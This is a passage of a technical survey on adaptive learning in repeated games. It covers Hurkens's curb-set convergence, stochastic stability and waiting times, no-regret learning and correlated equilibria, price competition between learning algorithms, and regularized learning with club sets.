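For example, m rounds of the same strict equilibrium form a recurrent class on their own, and Young called such a class a convention. He proved that play reaches a convention if each sample covers a small enough part of the memory and the game is weakly acyclic, meaning that from every profile some sequence of single-player best replies leads to a strict equilibrium. The four-by-four game is not weakly acyclic, because best replies from (1,1) form a cycle.

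### Hurkens's theorem

In *Learning by Forgetful Players*, Hurkens (1994) proved a result for all finite games. His players rule out any action that the opponent has not used in the last m rounds, but they can hold any belief over the remaining actions. He suggests that this range of beliefs could arise because players hear about many past cases, drawn with replacement, without noticing repetitions, or because the population contains optimists, pessimists and people in between, who read the same record differently.

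If the memory is long enough, play ends in a minimal curb set with probability one, and each minimal curb set contains exactly one recurrent class. The proof constructs a lucky path from an arbitrary state:

1. Start with the block that contains only the latest profile. If it is not a curb set, some player has a best reply outside it and may play that action next. Enlarge the block to include the new action and repeat. In the four-by-four game the block starts with two actions and can't exceed eight, so it becomes a curb set within seven rounds, counting the first.
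2. This curb set contains a minimal one. Every action in a minimal curb set is a best reply to some belief over that set, so the players may use the next four rounds to play all of its actions.
3. The players may then repeat the last of these profiles until they have forgotten everything older. From then on they remember only actions in the minimal curb set, and all their best replies lie in it too.

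The first two steps use a memory of 7 + 4 = 11 rounds. In general, Hurkens's bound is the total number of actions, minus the number of players, plus one, plus the largest number of actions any player has. Shorter memories may also work.

The lucky path is improbable at any given time. But because there are finitely many states, we can choose a number of rounds L and a probability δ > 0 such that play from any state reaches a minimal curb set within L rounds with probability at least δ. The probability that play has not reached one after rL rounds is at most (1 − δ)ʳ, which tends to zero as r grows.

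Once play enters a minimal curb set, every profile in the set recurs infinitely often. When players in the block take turns choosing best replies, they visit only six of its nine profiles. Hurkens's players also reach the other three, (2,1), (1,3) and (3,2), where both earn −1, because they choose simultaneously and may base their beliefs on different parts of the record.

Benisch and colleagues' algorithm finds the minimal curb sets, which by the theorem are where such learners can end up. It can therefore be used to forecast the learners' behaviour without simulating them.

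### When memory or sampling is unsuitable

Hurkens constructs a four-by-four game to show why memory must not be too short. Each player has one safe action and three risky ones. Each player earns 4 if both play safe and 2 if only one does. A risky action earns its player 5 against one of the opponent's risky actions and 0 against the other two. The only equilibrium is for both to play safe, and it is strict, so it is also the only minimal curb set.

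Suppose the players remember two rounds and have recently played only risky actions. Each then expects at most two different actions from the other and gives one of them a probability of at least 1/2. The best reply to that action pays at least 2.5 on average, while the safe action pays 2, so neither player ever plays the safe action. With a memory of three rounds, a player may remember all three risky actions and consider them equally likely. Every risky action then pays 5/3 on average, so the safe action becomes the best reply.

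Sampling the entire memory can also prevent convergence. In an example from Bokrantz, two players each decide whether to yield. If exactly one yields, that player earns 1 and the other earns √2. Otherwise both earn nothing. If the players sample the entire memory (k = m) and their choices matched in every remembered round, they see identical frequencies and make the same choice again, so they never coordinate. The irrational payoff rules out ties, which might otherwise lead them to choose differently. If k < m, the players can draw different samples and break the symmetry.

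In the four-by-four game, m = 18 and k = 9 are enough for adaptive play to reach a minimal curb set. For nine rounds, both players may keep drawing the same nine past rounds, and so repeat one profile nine times. If both are playing 4, or neither is, they can sample this run from then on and stay in the corresponding set. If only one is playing 4, that player can keep drawing the old sample while the other samples the run of 4s and switches to 4.

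Players must also be able to observe the strategies that others used. In a game played in stages, they may see only the moves that occurred, not what the others would have done at points that play did not reach. Hurkens gives a game in which a player combines two past outcomes into a strategy that the opponent has not recently used, replies to it, and so leaves the minimal curb set.

### Other learners and their sets

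Hurkens varied his players in several ways, and most of the resulting sets correspond to closure conditions from the static theory.

| Change to the players | Where play settles, given enough memory |
|---|---|
| Some copy a recent action from their own role | Minimal curb set |
| Some anticipate the others' best replies, any number of steps ahead | Minimal curb set, even with a memory of one round |
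| They avoid weakly dominated replies | Minimal curb* set |
| They may believe that opponents' choices are correlated | Minimal sCURB set |
| Small random errors affect their beliefs | Minimal robust set, which in generic games matches a persistent retract |

Kets and Voorneveld (*Learning to be Prepared*, 2005) instead changed how players choose among equally good replies. Their players take the best reply they used most recently, out of habit or because it comes to mind first. Play then settles in a minimal prep set, which needs to contain at least one best reply to each belief. Their bound on memory for the four-by-four game is 8 rounds, compared with Hurkens's 11.

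The difference matters in Basu and Weibull's two-row game, where Row is indifferent between Top and Bottom when Column plays Left. Hurkens's players keep playing all the actions, because the game has no smaller curb set. Kets and Voorneveld's players settle on (Top, Left) or (Bottom, Left), provided they have used each of their actions at least once. Otherwise they may settle in a minimal prep set of the smaller game made up of the actions they have used, even if better actions exist. In the four-by-four game, both kinds of player end up at (4,4) or in the nine-profile block.

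### Rare mistakes and stochastic stability

Young added mistakes to the model to select among its possible long-run outcomes. With a small probability ε, a player ignores the sample and picks an action at random. The chain can then move from any state to any other, so play is never confined to one set forever, and the long-run share of time in each state no longer depends on the start. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not vanish as ε tends to zero. According to *The Evolution of Conventions*, in games with two players and two actions each, these states are essentially the risk-dominant equilibria, which are safer when players are unsure what the other will do. In larger games, the two can differ.

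The calculation relies on counting mistakes. A move that needs r mistakes has a probability of order εʳ, so when ε is small, the routes that need the fewest mistakes are by far the most likely. With two sets, play spends almost all its time in the one that takes more mistakes to leave. With more sets, the theorist finds, for each set, the tree of moves that leads to it from all the others with the fewest total mistakes. The set with the lowest total is stochastically stable.

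For the four-by-four game with m = 18 and k = 9, the number of 4s in a sample determines the reply.

| 4s among nine sampled actions | Action 4 pays | Best of actions 1 to 3 pays | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2/9 | At most −3/9 | 4 |
| 3 | −6/9 | Between −6/9 and 0 | One of 1 to 3, sometimes tied with 4 |
| 2 | −10/9 | At least −3/9 | One of 1 to 3 |

At (4,4), one player must therefore make six mistakes before the other has a reason to switch actions. If Column plays 1 six times by mistake, Row may sample all six and reply with 1 for several rounds. Column may then sample six of Row's 1s and reply with 2. From there both players can draw samples without any 4s until no 4s remain in memory.

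Three mistakes are enough to leave the block. If Column plays 4 three times by mistake, Row may sample these three plays together with two plays each of actions 1, 2 and 3. All four actions then tie for Row, who may choose 4. After Row has done this four times, Column may sample all four of those plays, and action 4 becomes Column's only best reply. Leaving (4,4) takes six mistakes, compared with three for the block, so (4,4) is stochastically stable.

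Leaving the block takes three mistakes if players sometimes choose action 4 in a tie and four if they never do, but the selection is the same in both cases. Sampling with replacement, as in Hurkens's rule, does change the selection, because Row may count a single mistake six times or more. One mistake is then enough to leave either set, and both keep a positive share of time as ε vanishes. Hurkens reports that, under his rule, mistakes never select one minimal curb set over another in two-player games.

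They can do so with three players. In his example each player chooses a or b, and everyone earns 1, 0, 1 or 2 when 0, 1, 2 or 3 players, respectively, choose b. One mistaken b is enough to start a move away from all-a, because a player who expects one a and one b from the others prefers b. Leaving all-b takes at least two mistakes, so all-b is selected.

Durieu, Solal and Tercieux (2011), in *Adaptive learning and p-best response sets*, add rare mistakes to two versions of fictitious play with finite memory and sampling, one with joint beliefs about the opponents and one with independent beliefs. A p-best-response set contains all of a player's best replies whenever that player believes with probability at least p that the opponents will play within the set, so a lower p allows for more doubt. If p and the mistake rate are low enough, only actions in the unique minimal p-best-response set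 can be selected in the long run.

With two players, if a set meets the condition for p below 1/2, players choose actions in it even when each expects the other to play outside it more often than not. Given large enough samples, play therefore enters the set more easily than it leaves. In the four-by-four game this set is (4,4), but the result excludes nothing when p is at or below the set's threshold of 3/7.

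### The waiting-time objection

Stochastic stability describes the long run, which may be longer than anyone cares about. Suppose each player errs independently with probability ε in each round and then picks each of the four actions equally often. In the block, nobody chooses 4 deliberately until the opponent has played it by mistake three times within 18 rounds. The probability that some player completes such a triple in a given round is at most

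2 · 136 · (ε/4)³,

where 136 is the number of ways to place the two earlier mistakes in the previous 17 rounds. The expected wait is at least the inverse of this probability. For leaving (4,4), the corresponding bound is 2 · 6,188 · (3ε/4)⁶.

| Mistake rate ε | Rounds to leave the block, at least | Rounds to leave (4,4), at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 235 | 454 |
| 1% | 235,000 | 454 million |
| 0.1% | 235 million | 454 trillion |

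The actual waits are longer, because most triples do not move play out of the block. If Column's memory contains three 4s and five each of the other actions, Row draws the required sample only about 2% of the time, and even then faces a tie. At a mistake rate of 1%, players who meet once a day would need more than 600 years on average to leave the block, while programs that play once a second might need only days. Until play leaves the block, the starting point determines which set it is in, so a forecaster has better reason to name both minimal curb sets than the selected one alone.

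Arieli and Young, in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, found that when independent shocks drive individual replies, the time to get close to equilibrium can grow exponentially with population size, even if payoffs are very simple.

One response is that people often interact only with neighbours, as in Glenn Ellison's 1993 model. Suppose a Row agent and a Column agent sit at each point of a large ring, and each replies to the latest actions of the opposing agents at the two neighbouring points. Everyone starts in the block, and then all four agents at two adjacent points play 4 by mistake. These agents, and those one point further out, each now see action 4 at one of their two neighbouring points. This frequency of 1/2 exceeds 3/7, so they all play 4 next. The group playing 4 grows by one point at each end every round, so four mistakes are enough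 to spread action 4 around a ring of any length. A longer ring also has more places where those mistakes can happen. This response works only where interaction is local.

Another reply is that real mistake rates may not be tiny. Gabriel Kreindler and Peyton Young showed in 2013 that with enough noise, even large populations without local interaction can quickly reach the selected equilibrium in two-action coordination games. But frequent mistakes also weaken the prediction. At a mistake rate of 10%, the two bounds in the table differ by less than a factor of two, and the theorem about vanishing mistakes no longer guarantees that play is nearly always at (4,4).

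The selection also depends on which mistakes are likely. In *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, Ille lets mistake rates and sample sizes vary with the loss from a wrong choice, and finds that this can change the selected state in two-by-two coordination games without a certain symmetry. In the four-by-four game, (4,4) would be favoured further if mistakes that lose more were rarer, because a player loses 4 by a mistake there and between 2 and 3 by playing 4 in the block.

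### Where the proofs need a fixed process

Hurkens assumes that players use the same rule in every round, so the chain's transition probabilities do not change over time (the chain is time-homogeneous). The convergence proof relies on this to apply the same δ to every stretch of L rounds. If the probability of reaching a minimal curb set instead started at 1/4 and halved with each stretch, there would be about a 58% chance that play never reached one. The probability could fall in this way if players gradually stopped drawing varied samples.

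Mistake counting requires even more constancy, because the long-run shares are calculated for one fixed set of transition probabilities. If these probabilities change before play has moved between sets a few times, we can infer little from the shares about where play is.

Fictitious play is a fixed rule, but its chain is not homogeneous, because each new round counts for less. In *Learning Dynamics in Games with Stochastic Perturbations*, Kaniovski and Young (1995) therefore used a different method, stochastic approximation, to analyse a noisy generalisation of fictitious play. They proved that in two-by-two games this process converges almost surely to a point close to a stable Nash equilibrium.

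The part of Hurkens's proof showing that play stays inside a minimal curb set needs much weaker assumptions. Once the players remember only actions in the set, they stay there as long as payoffs are fixed and everyone keeps choosing best replies to beliefs over remembered actions, even if their sampling changes from round to round. If an agent's rule changes and it stops choosing such best replies, it can leave the set immediately.

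## Sets that the average of play approaches

Hurkens's theorem applies to players who choose best replies to what they remember. Many learning algorithms work differently but have a guarantee about how well they perform in hindsight. Such guarantees alone are enough to derive a set-valued prediction for the record of play, meaning the share of rounds in which each profile has occurred.

### External and swap regret

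Suppose that in round t a player chooses action aₜ, the others choose oₜ, and the player earns u(aₜ, oₜ). After T rounds, the player's external regret is

max over actions b of Σ [u(b, oₜ) − u(aₜ, oₜ)],

where the sum runs over all T rounds. This is the payoff of the best fixed action in hindsight minus the payoff actually earned. Swap regret allows more alternatives. A swap rule φ assigns a replacement to each action, such as "2 instead of 1, and everything else as before". The player's swap regret is

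max over swap rules φ of Σ [u(φ(aₜ), oₜ) − u(aₜ, oₜ)].

One swap rule replaces every action with the same action b, so swap regret is at least as large as external regret. An algorithm has no regret of a given kind if, whatever the other players do, that regret divided by T tends to zero or below with probability one.

James Hannan showed in the 1950s that algorithms without external regret exist. A simple one is Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching, which never chooses actions whose regret is negative and chooses each of the others with probability proportional to its regret. Suppose Column has played action 1 in 60 rounds and action 2 in 40, and Row has earned −50 in total. Always playing 1, 2, 3 or 4 would have earned Row 60, −20, −40 or −200. The regrets are therefore 110, 30, 10 and −150, and Row next plays 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 11/15, 3/15 and 1/15.

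Fictitious play has no such guarantee. In the previous section's yielding game, with payoffs of 1 and √2, two players who use fictitious play and start with the same action never coordinate, so they earn nothing in every round. In *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) calculate that the best fixed action would have earned each of them at least √2/(1 + √2), or about 0.59, per round.

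Both kinds of regret hold the other players' actions fixed. A firm that kept its price high may regret not undercutting its rival, even if undercutting would have started a price war. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes external regret along one observed path from policy regret, which would account for the rival's response.

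### From small regret to equilibrium

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws an action profile from a known distribution and privately tells each player their own action. No player can gain by following a swap rule instead of the instructions. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by committing to one action before hearing the instruction. Every correlated equilibrium is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent.

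Learning agents need no mediator. Let z(a, o) be the share of the first T rounds in which the player chose a and the others chose o. If we group the rounds by profile, external regret per round becomes

max over b of Σ z(a, o) [u(b, o) − u(a, o)],

where the sum now runs over profiles. A distribution z is a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when this maximum is at most zero for every player. The expression is continuous in z, so if every player's regret per round tends to zero or below, every limit point of the record satisfies the condition. The distributions over profiles form a compact set, so a record that kept returning to some fixed distance from the coarse correlated equilibria would have a limit point outside them, which is a contradiction. The distance therefore tends to zero. Replacing b with φ(a) gives the same proof for swap regret and correlated equilibria.

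The argument uses only the size of each player's regret, so the players may use different algorithms, as Viossat and Zapechelnyuk note. An agent may even change algorithms midway, provided its regret over the whole record still becomes negligible per round. In this respect the result is much less demanding than theorems that need a stationary learning rule. But the payoffs must stay fixed, because the proof assigns each profile the same payoff every time it occurs.

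Convergence to a set is a weak conclusion, because the average of play may keep moving within the set. Even if it converges to a point, that point need not be a Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, however, the two players' separate action frequencies in any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium.

### The four-by-four game

A mediator can draw one of the profiles (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3) and (3,1), each with probability 1/6. Each player earns 1 in three of these profiles and 0 in the other three, so the average payoff is 1/2, compared with 0 at the mixed equilibrium on actions 1 to 3. If the mediator tells Row to play 1, Row knows that Column will play 1 or 2 with equal probability.

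| Row's action | Payoff against 1 | Payoff against 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **2** | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| **4** | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Row therefore does best to obey. If the mediator tells Column to play 1, Row will play 1 or 3 with equal probability, and Column's actions 1 to 4 give Column average payoffs of 1/2, 0, −1/2 and −2. The same reasoning applies when Column is told to play 2 or 3, because replacing 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and 3 with 1 for both players leaves the payoffs in the block unchanged. Neither player gains by disobeying, so the distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

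Players who take turns switching to best replies produce this record over each full cycle. Neither player has positive swap regret, yet in every round one of them has a strictly better reply. If Row could anticipate Column's sequence of actions, Row would earn 1 in every round instead of 1/2 on average. Swap regret does not measure this gain because a swap rule depends only on the player's own action, not on the round or the history.

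Fictitious play in the same block produces a different record. A fictitious player always chooses the action with the highest running total, so external regret can grow only in rounds where the leading action changes, and by at most 2 each time. Each run is at least twice as long as the one before it, so these changes become rare enough that regret per round goes to zero. The record therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria but never converges to a single one.

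The average of play doesn't approach the set of correlated equilibria. Apart from rounding, each run is as long as twice the previous run plus the two runs before that, so the ratio between successive runs tends to about 2.55. Row plays action 1 during a run of (1,1) and then during a run of (1,2) that is about 2.55 times as long. Over the two runs Row earns about 0.28 per round, while action 2 would have earned about 0.44. Row could gain the same amount by replacing either of its other two actions in the same way, so swap regret per round stays positive.

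Viossat and Zapechelnyuk proved a similar result for regret matching and related rules in one of Shapley's three-action games. The players' action frequencies approach either the even mixture or the hexagonal path that a continuous-time version of fictitious play follows.

Both regret conditions also permit outcomes that the minimal curb sets exclude. An even mixture of any two correlated equilibria is a correlated equilibrium, so the players could spend half of all rounds at (4,4) and half in the block. They could also miscoordinate often, with exactly one of them playing 4. Let m be the share of such rounds, d the share of (4,4) and e the share of rounds in the block. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, neither player gains by always playing 4. Adding the two players' conditions gives 4m ≤ 5e, since their payoffs in the block sum to at most 1. Neither player gains by always playing one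 of the other actions either, which gives 2m ≤ 8d + e. Since m + d + e = 1, m is at most 20/39, or about 51%.

For correlated equilibria, the second inequality tightens to m ≤ 4d, and the limit falls to 20/41, or about 49%. Each limit is attainable. The predictions therefore rule out miscoordination in every round but allow it in about half of them.

### No regret with only dominated actions

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk found a more serious weakness. Players may have no external regret while choosing only strictly dominated actions, which give a lower payoff than some alternative whatever the opponent does. *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) gives the version below. The game is symmetric, so the table shows only Row's payoffs. Column gets what Row would get if the two players swapped actions.

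| Row's payoff | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| **Row plays C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Row plays D** | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Action B always pays 1/3 less than A, and D always pays 1/3 less than C. Suppose the players choose (B,B) in half the rounds and (D,D) in the other half. Each earns 2/3 per round. Always playing A would have earned 1 against B and 0 against D, or 1/2 on average, and always playing C would also have averaged 1/2. Always playing B or always playing D would have averaged 1/6. Every fixed action would have earned at least 1/6 less per round than actual play, so external regret is negative.

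The players do well because they coordinate, and a fixed action would lose that coordination in half of the rounds. The example works for any penalty of up to 1/2 on the dominated actions. However, swap regret is 1/3 per round, because replacing B with A and D with C would have earned 1 per round. No correlated equilibrium includes a strictly dominated action, because a player told to choose it would gain by switching.

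Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that the frequency of strictly dominated actions tends to zero in two-player games under regret matching and related rules, which choose only actions with positive regret whenever there are any. But this result depends on how the rules choose actions, which the regret guarantee does not specify. Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, point out that for every coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-player game, some pair of no-external-regret algorithms leads to it. The algorithms could, for example, follow a fixed schedule and switch to regret matching if the other player departs from it. A forecaster who knows only that both algorithms have no external regret therefore cannot exclude the dominated outcome.

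Viossat and Zapechelnyuk also connect regret to curb sets. A player using regret matching can leave a curb set, because an action outside it has positive regret if it would have earned more than the player did, even if it is not a best reply. But if the record is late enough and close enough to a coarse correlated equilibrium inside the curb set, play stays in the set with high probability. The block in the four-by-four game has an extra margin of safety, because players whose whole record lies in the block have earned at least −1 per round, while action 4 would have earned −2 and so has negative regret.

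Regularized learning, another large family of no-regret algorithms, also calls for a separate analysis of players' day-to-day strategies.

### Prices on a grid

In price competition, much can depend on the kind of regret. Two firms sell the same product, which costs each of them c per unit, and choose prices from the grid 1/k, 2/k, …, 1. The firm with the lower price p serves the whole demand f(p), and the firms split demand if they tie. Demand never rises with price.

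Maiti and colleagues proved that when cost is below 1, each firm's expected profit in every correlated equilibrium is at most f(c + 1/k)/k, the profit from serving all demand at a price one grid step above cost. If anyone buys at that price, neither firm charges more than two steps above cost. Jann and Schottmüller had already found in 2015 that profits are zero when prices are continuous.

To see why, suppose the highest price p that either firm ever charges is at least three steps above cost. A firm charging p sells only when the rival also charges p, and then serves half the demand. Charging one step less in those rounds would pay more, because the firm's sales would double while its margin fell by at most a third. If the rival never matches p, the firm earns nothing at p and would gain by charging one step above cost. The rival's price is above cost in these rounds, since a rival charging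 exactly cost would itself gain by raising its price a step. In either case the firm has a profitable swap, which contradicts correlated equilibrium.

A fixed deviation is much less attractive, because a firm that always undercuts also gives up the high price in rounds where both firms would have charged it. Suppose costs are zero and one buyer per round pays up to 100 cents. Both firms always charge the same price, drawn at random between 36 and 100 cents so that it is at least p with probability 36/p. The average price is about 72 cents, and each firm earns about 36.2 cents per round. A firm that always charged p instead would sell only when the other firm's price was at least p, and would earn at most p · 36/p = 36 cents.

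This is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. In any correlated equilibrium of the same market, however, the price is at most 2 cents and each firm earns at most 1 cent. Requiring no swap regret rules out the high prices, because a firm told to charge 100 cents earns 50 cents on average but could earn 99 cents by charging 99.

For every demand function that never rises with price, Maiti and colleagues constructed a coarse correlated equilibrium in which each of two firms earns at least 1/(4e²), or about 3.4%, of the monopoly profit. In numerical calculations for four standard demand functions, the most profitable coarse correlated equilibrium gave each firm about 1/e, or 37%, of the monopoly profit. The possible profits shrink exponentially as more firms enter and are negligible with more than five. However, for one market in which buyers see two sellers' products as imperfect substitutes,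 *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) shows that for any price level, there is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which both prices always exceed it.

One firm with no swap regret isn't enough to guarantee low prices. With constant demand, Maiti and colleagues found equilibria in which one firm has no swap regret, the other has no external regret, and both earn a share of monopoly profit that doesn't shrink to zero as the grid gets finer. Their proof guarantees only tiny shares, around 0.01% or less, so we can't infer much about the size of the problem from this result alone. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) gives a stronger reason for concern, which is that if one seller uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, the next seller has a strong incentive to choose an algorithm that keeps prices high for both. With three or more firms, prices stay near cost if at least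 two have no swap regret.

These theorems describe what a regret guarantee permits. Maiti and colleagues stress that the theorems don't imply that two typical no-external-regret algorithms will sustain high prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) proves that several important learning algorithms converge to equilibrium in such markets, including when the cheapest seller takes all the demand.

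Even vanishing swap regret may not determine the price if one firm has lower costs than the other. The higher-cost firm earns nothing in any correlated equilibrium, but in simulations by Maiti and colleagues, the most common price could be well below that firm's cost and varied with the algorithms' learning rates.

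## Regularized learning and sets closed under better replies

Under fictitious play, a player always chooses the action with the highest running total, however small its lead. Regularized learning smooths this choice. Its standard family of rules, follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), includes many common no-regret algorithms. An FTRL player's mixed strategy is a known function of the running totals, so theorists can track the strategies themselves as well as the average of play.

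### Scores, penalty and choice map

An FTRL player keeps a score for every action. After each round, the player adds to each score the payoff that action would have earned against the others' play, multiplied by a step size γ. A choice map then turns the scores y into a mixed strategy:

Q(y) = the mixed strategy x that maximises Σ y(a) x(a) − h(x).

The sum is the average score under x. Maximising it alone would put all probability on the action with the highest score. The penalty h usually has the form Σ θ(x(a)), where θ is convex. It is lowest when the player randomises evenly, so it moves the strategy towards an even mix.

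Suppose Row's scores start at zero, γ is 0.01, and Column has played action 1 in 60 rounds and action 2 in 40 rounds of the four-by-four game. Row's scores are now 0.6, −0.2, −0.4 and −2. Row's next strategy depends on the penalty.

| Penalty | θ(p) | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fictitious play) | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Euclidean | p²/2 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
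| Entropy | p log p | 53% | 24% | 19% | 4% |
| Square root | −4√p | 40% | 25% | 23% | 12% |

A penalty is steep if its slope θ′(p) falls to minus infinity as p approaches zero. The entropy and square-root penalties are steep, so they keep every action's probability above zero. The Euclidean penalty is not steep, so a player who uses it can give an action zero probability.

### The replicator and projection dynamics

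In continuous time, the score of each action a grows at the rate v(a), its expected payoff against the others' current mixed strategies. The penalty determines how the strategy changes in response to the scores.

With the entropy penalty, the maximum satisfies y(a) − log x(a) − 1 = λ for every action, where λ is the same number for all of them. Solving for x(a) shows that it is proportional to exp(y(a)). This is the exponential-weights rule, also called Hedge. Differentiating log x(a) with respect to time gives the growth rate of x(a), which is v(a) minus the average of v weighted by the current probabilities. That average is the player's expected payoff u, so

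dx(a)/dt = x(a) [v(a) − u].

This is the replicator dynamic, which biologists also use to model natural selection. An action's share grows when the action earns more than the player's average payoff and shrinks when it earns less.

With the Euclidean penalty, the maximum satisfies y(a) − x(a) = λ for every action in use. Differentiating gives dx(a)/dt = v(a) − dλ/dt. The probabilities must keep summing to one, so dλ/dt equals the plain average of v over the actions in use, and

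dx(a)/dt = v(a) − (average of v over the actions in use).

This is the projection dynamic. A rare action that earns more than this average gains probability as fast as a common one, whereas under the replicator dynamic its probability would grow slowly at first.

Both dynamics have very low regret. Kwon and Mertikopoulos showed that in continuous time an FTRL player's total regret is at most the difference between the highest and lowest values of h, however long play lasts. For the entropy penalty and four actions, this bound is log 4, or about 1.4.

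### Which points attract play

Under the replicator dynamic, a point is stable and attracting exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium. This result is part of the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. According to Boone and Mertikopoulos, later work extended it to FTRL in continuous time, and Giannou and colleagues then extended it to a range of discrete-time algorithms.

The strict equilibrium (4,4) shows why one direction holds. As long as both players play action 4 with probability above 3/7, it has a higher expected payoff than any other action, so its score rises relative to the others and its probability tends to one.

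For the other direction, an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability cannot attract play when the penalty is steep. The rate at which Row's scores change depends on Column's strategy but not on Row's own, and the same holds for Column. The flow therefore preserves volume in the space of score differences, whereas it would have to shrink the volume of a region around an attracting point. The argument resembles Hart and Mas-Colell's, in which zeros on the diagonal of a matrix ruled out stability.

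In the four-by-four game, (4,4) is therefore the only attracting point. Neither mixed equilibrium attracts play, and the one-point result cannot be used to predict what happens when players start near the nine-profile block.

### Closed blocks

A set of pure profiles is closed under better replies, or club, if no single player's better reply to a profile in the set leads outside it. A block is club if and only if, whatever the others play inside the block, each player gets a strictly lower payoff from every action outside it than from every action inside it.

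The nine-profile block meets this condition, because actions 1 to 3 yield a payoff of at least −1 against one another and action 4 yields −2 against each of them. A single profile is a club set exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. The only club blocks of the four-by-four game are therefore (4,4), the nine-profile block and the whole game.

The span of a set of pure profiles consists of all mixed profiles that put probability only on profiles in the set. For the nine-profile block, these are the mixed profiles in which neither player uses action 4. In the set version of the one-point result, the span of a block is stable and attracting exactly when the block is a club set.

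The main steps of the proof that club blocks attract are as follows:

1. Every outside action pays less than every inside action against play in the block. There are finitely many comparisons, so some positive margin holds in all of them. It also holds on average when the others randomise inside the block, and a slightly smaller margin holds when they put a little probability outside it.
2. Near the span, each outside action's score therefore falls steadily behind the score of every inside action.
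3. When one score falls far enough behind another, the choice map gives the losing action almost no probability. Otherwise the player could shift probability to the leading action and gain more in average score than the penalty could cost.
4. As the outside probabilities shrink, play moves closer to the span, so the comparisons in step 1 continue to hold.

In the example we can calculate how close is close enough. Suppose Column plays action 4 with probability q. Each of Row's actions 1 to 3 pays at least −1 when Column stays in the block and −2 when Column plays 4, so its expected payoff is at least

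−(1 − q) − 2q = −1 − q.

As before, Row's action 4 has an expected payoff of 4q − 2. Each of the first three actions therefore beats action 4 by at least 1 − 5q, and the same holds for Column. While both players play action 4 with probability below 1/5, both probabilities fall and play approaches the block, whichever penalty the players use and however they move among the other actions.

The larger of the two players' probabilities of playing action 4, q, falls at a rate of at least q(1 − q)(1 − 5q) under the replicator dynamic. If both probabilities start at 10%, they are below 0.1% within about 5.4 units of time. Under the projection dynamic, q falls at a rate of at least (1 − 5q)/2, so from the same start both players drop action 4 completely within 0.28 units.

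The threshold for q is higher if players choose best replies, because the best of actions 1 to 3 beats action 4 for any q below 1/3. But a regularized learner may be playing one of the worse of these three actions. For example, if Column plays 4 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise, Row gets −5/4 from action 2 and −1 from action 4, so a Row player with nearly all probability on action 2 would at first shift some of it to action 4. Play may still enter the block when q starts above 1/5, but this calculation doesn't guarantee it.

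### From exact payoffs to noisy ones

Klaus Ritzberger and Jörgen Weibull introduced club blocks in 1995 and proved that they attract play under the replicator dynamic. Their result assumes continuous time and players who respond to exact expected payoffs.

Real algorithms update in rounds and often have much less information. Boone and Mertikopoulos therefore studied discrete-time learners whose payoff estimates contain both systematic and random errors. These learners include optimistic algorithms, which extrapolate the next payoffs from the last two rounds, and algorithms that observe only the player's own payoff.

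A player of the last kind does not see what the other actions would have earned, so it has to estimate their payoffs. The usual method divides the payoff received by the probability of the chosen action and records zero for the rest. If Row plays action 3 with probability 0.1 and earns 1, the estimate is 10 for action 3 and 0 for the others. Row plays action 3 in a tenth of such rounds, so the estimate for action 3 is correct on average. The estimate can be very large when the probability is small, so the player limits it by occasionally choosing an action uniformly at random, and does this less often over time. With the entropy penalty, this algorithm is called EXP3.

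Because chance now affects the scores, play that starts close enough to the span of a club block should stay near it and converge to it with probability at least 1 − ε, for any tolerance ε. For the equivalence, Boone and Mertikopoulos assume that the penalty is steep. The systematic error must shrink like some power of the number of rounds n, and the random error must grow more slowly than √n. Step sizes may stay constant or shrink no faster than 1/n.

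In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) identified a gap in the 2023 proof. The proof covers only starting points at which every outside action's score is far below every inside action's, so it leaves out some points arbitrarily close to the block. For example, suppose Row plays action 1 with probability 99.8% and actions 2 and 4 with probability 0.1% each. Row is very close to the nine-profile block, but actions 2 and 4 have equal scores. The gap does not arise at a strict equilibrium, where each player has only one inside action.

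Cauvin and colleagues repaired the argument for continuous time by comparing each outside action with the player's average payoff. With the entropy penalty, they track −log x(a), which rises as an outside action a becomes rarer, even if some inside actions are equally rare. Their model also adds random shocks to the scores. These shocks never fade and may be correlated, as when congestion on one road affects every route that uses it. For steep penalties with a bounded θ, the equivalence between club blocks and attracting spans holds at any level of noise, including none.

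Noise can still carry play away from the block, but the risk falls quickly the closer play starts to it. Suppose both players use the entropy penalty and each score picks up independent noise with variance 1 per unit of time. If both players start with less than 0.01% probability on action 4, the bound from their proof implies at most about a 2.6% chance that either player's probability of action 4 ever reaches 1%.

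The result depends on noise entering through the scores. In a biological model by Fudenberg and Harris, shocks instead affect how fast populations reproduce, and any pure profile can be stable for some pattern of noise. In a model of imitation by Foster and Young, every pure profile becomes stable if the noise is high enough. Without noise, all these models reduce to the replicator dynamic, so anyone forecasting the behaviour of noisy learners has to specify what the noise affects.

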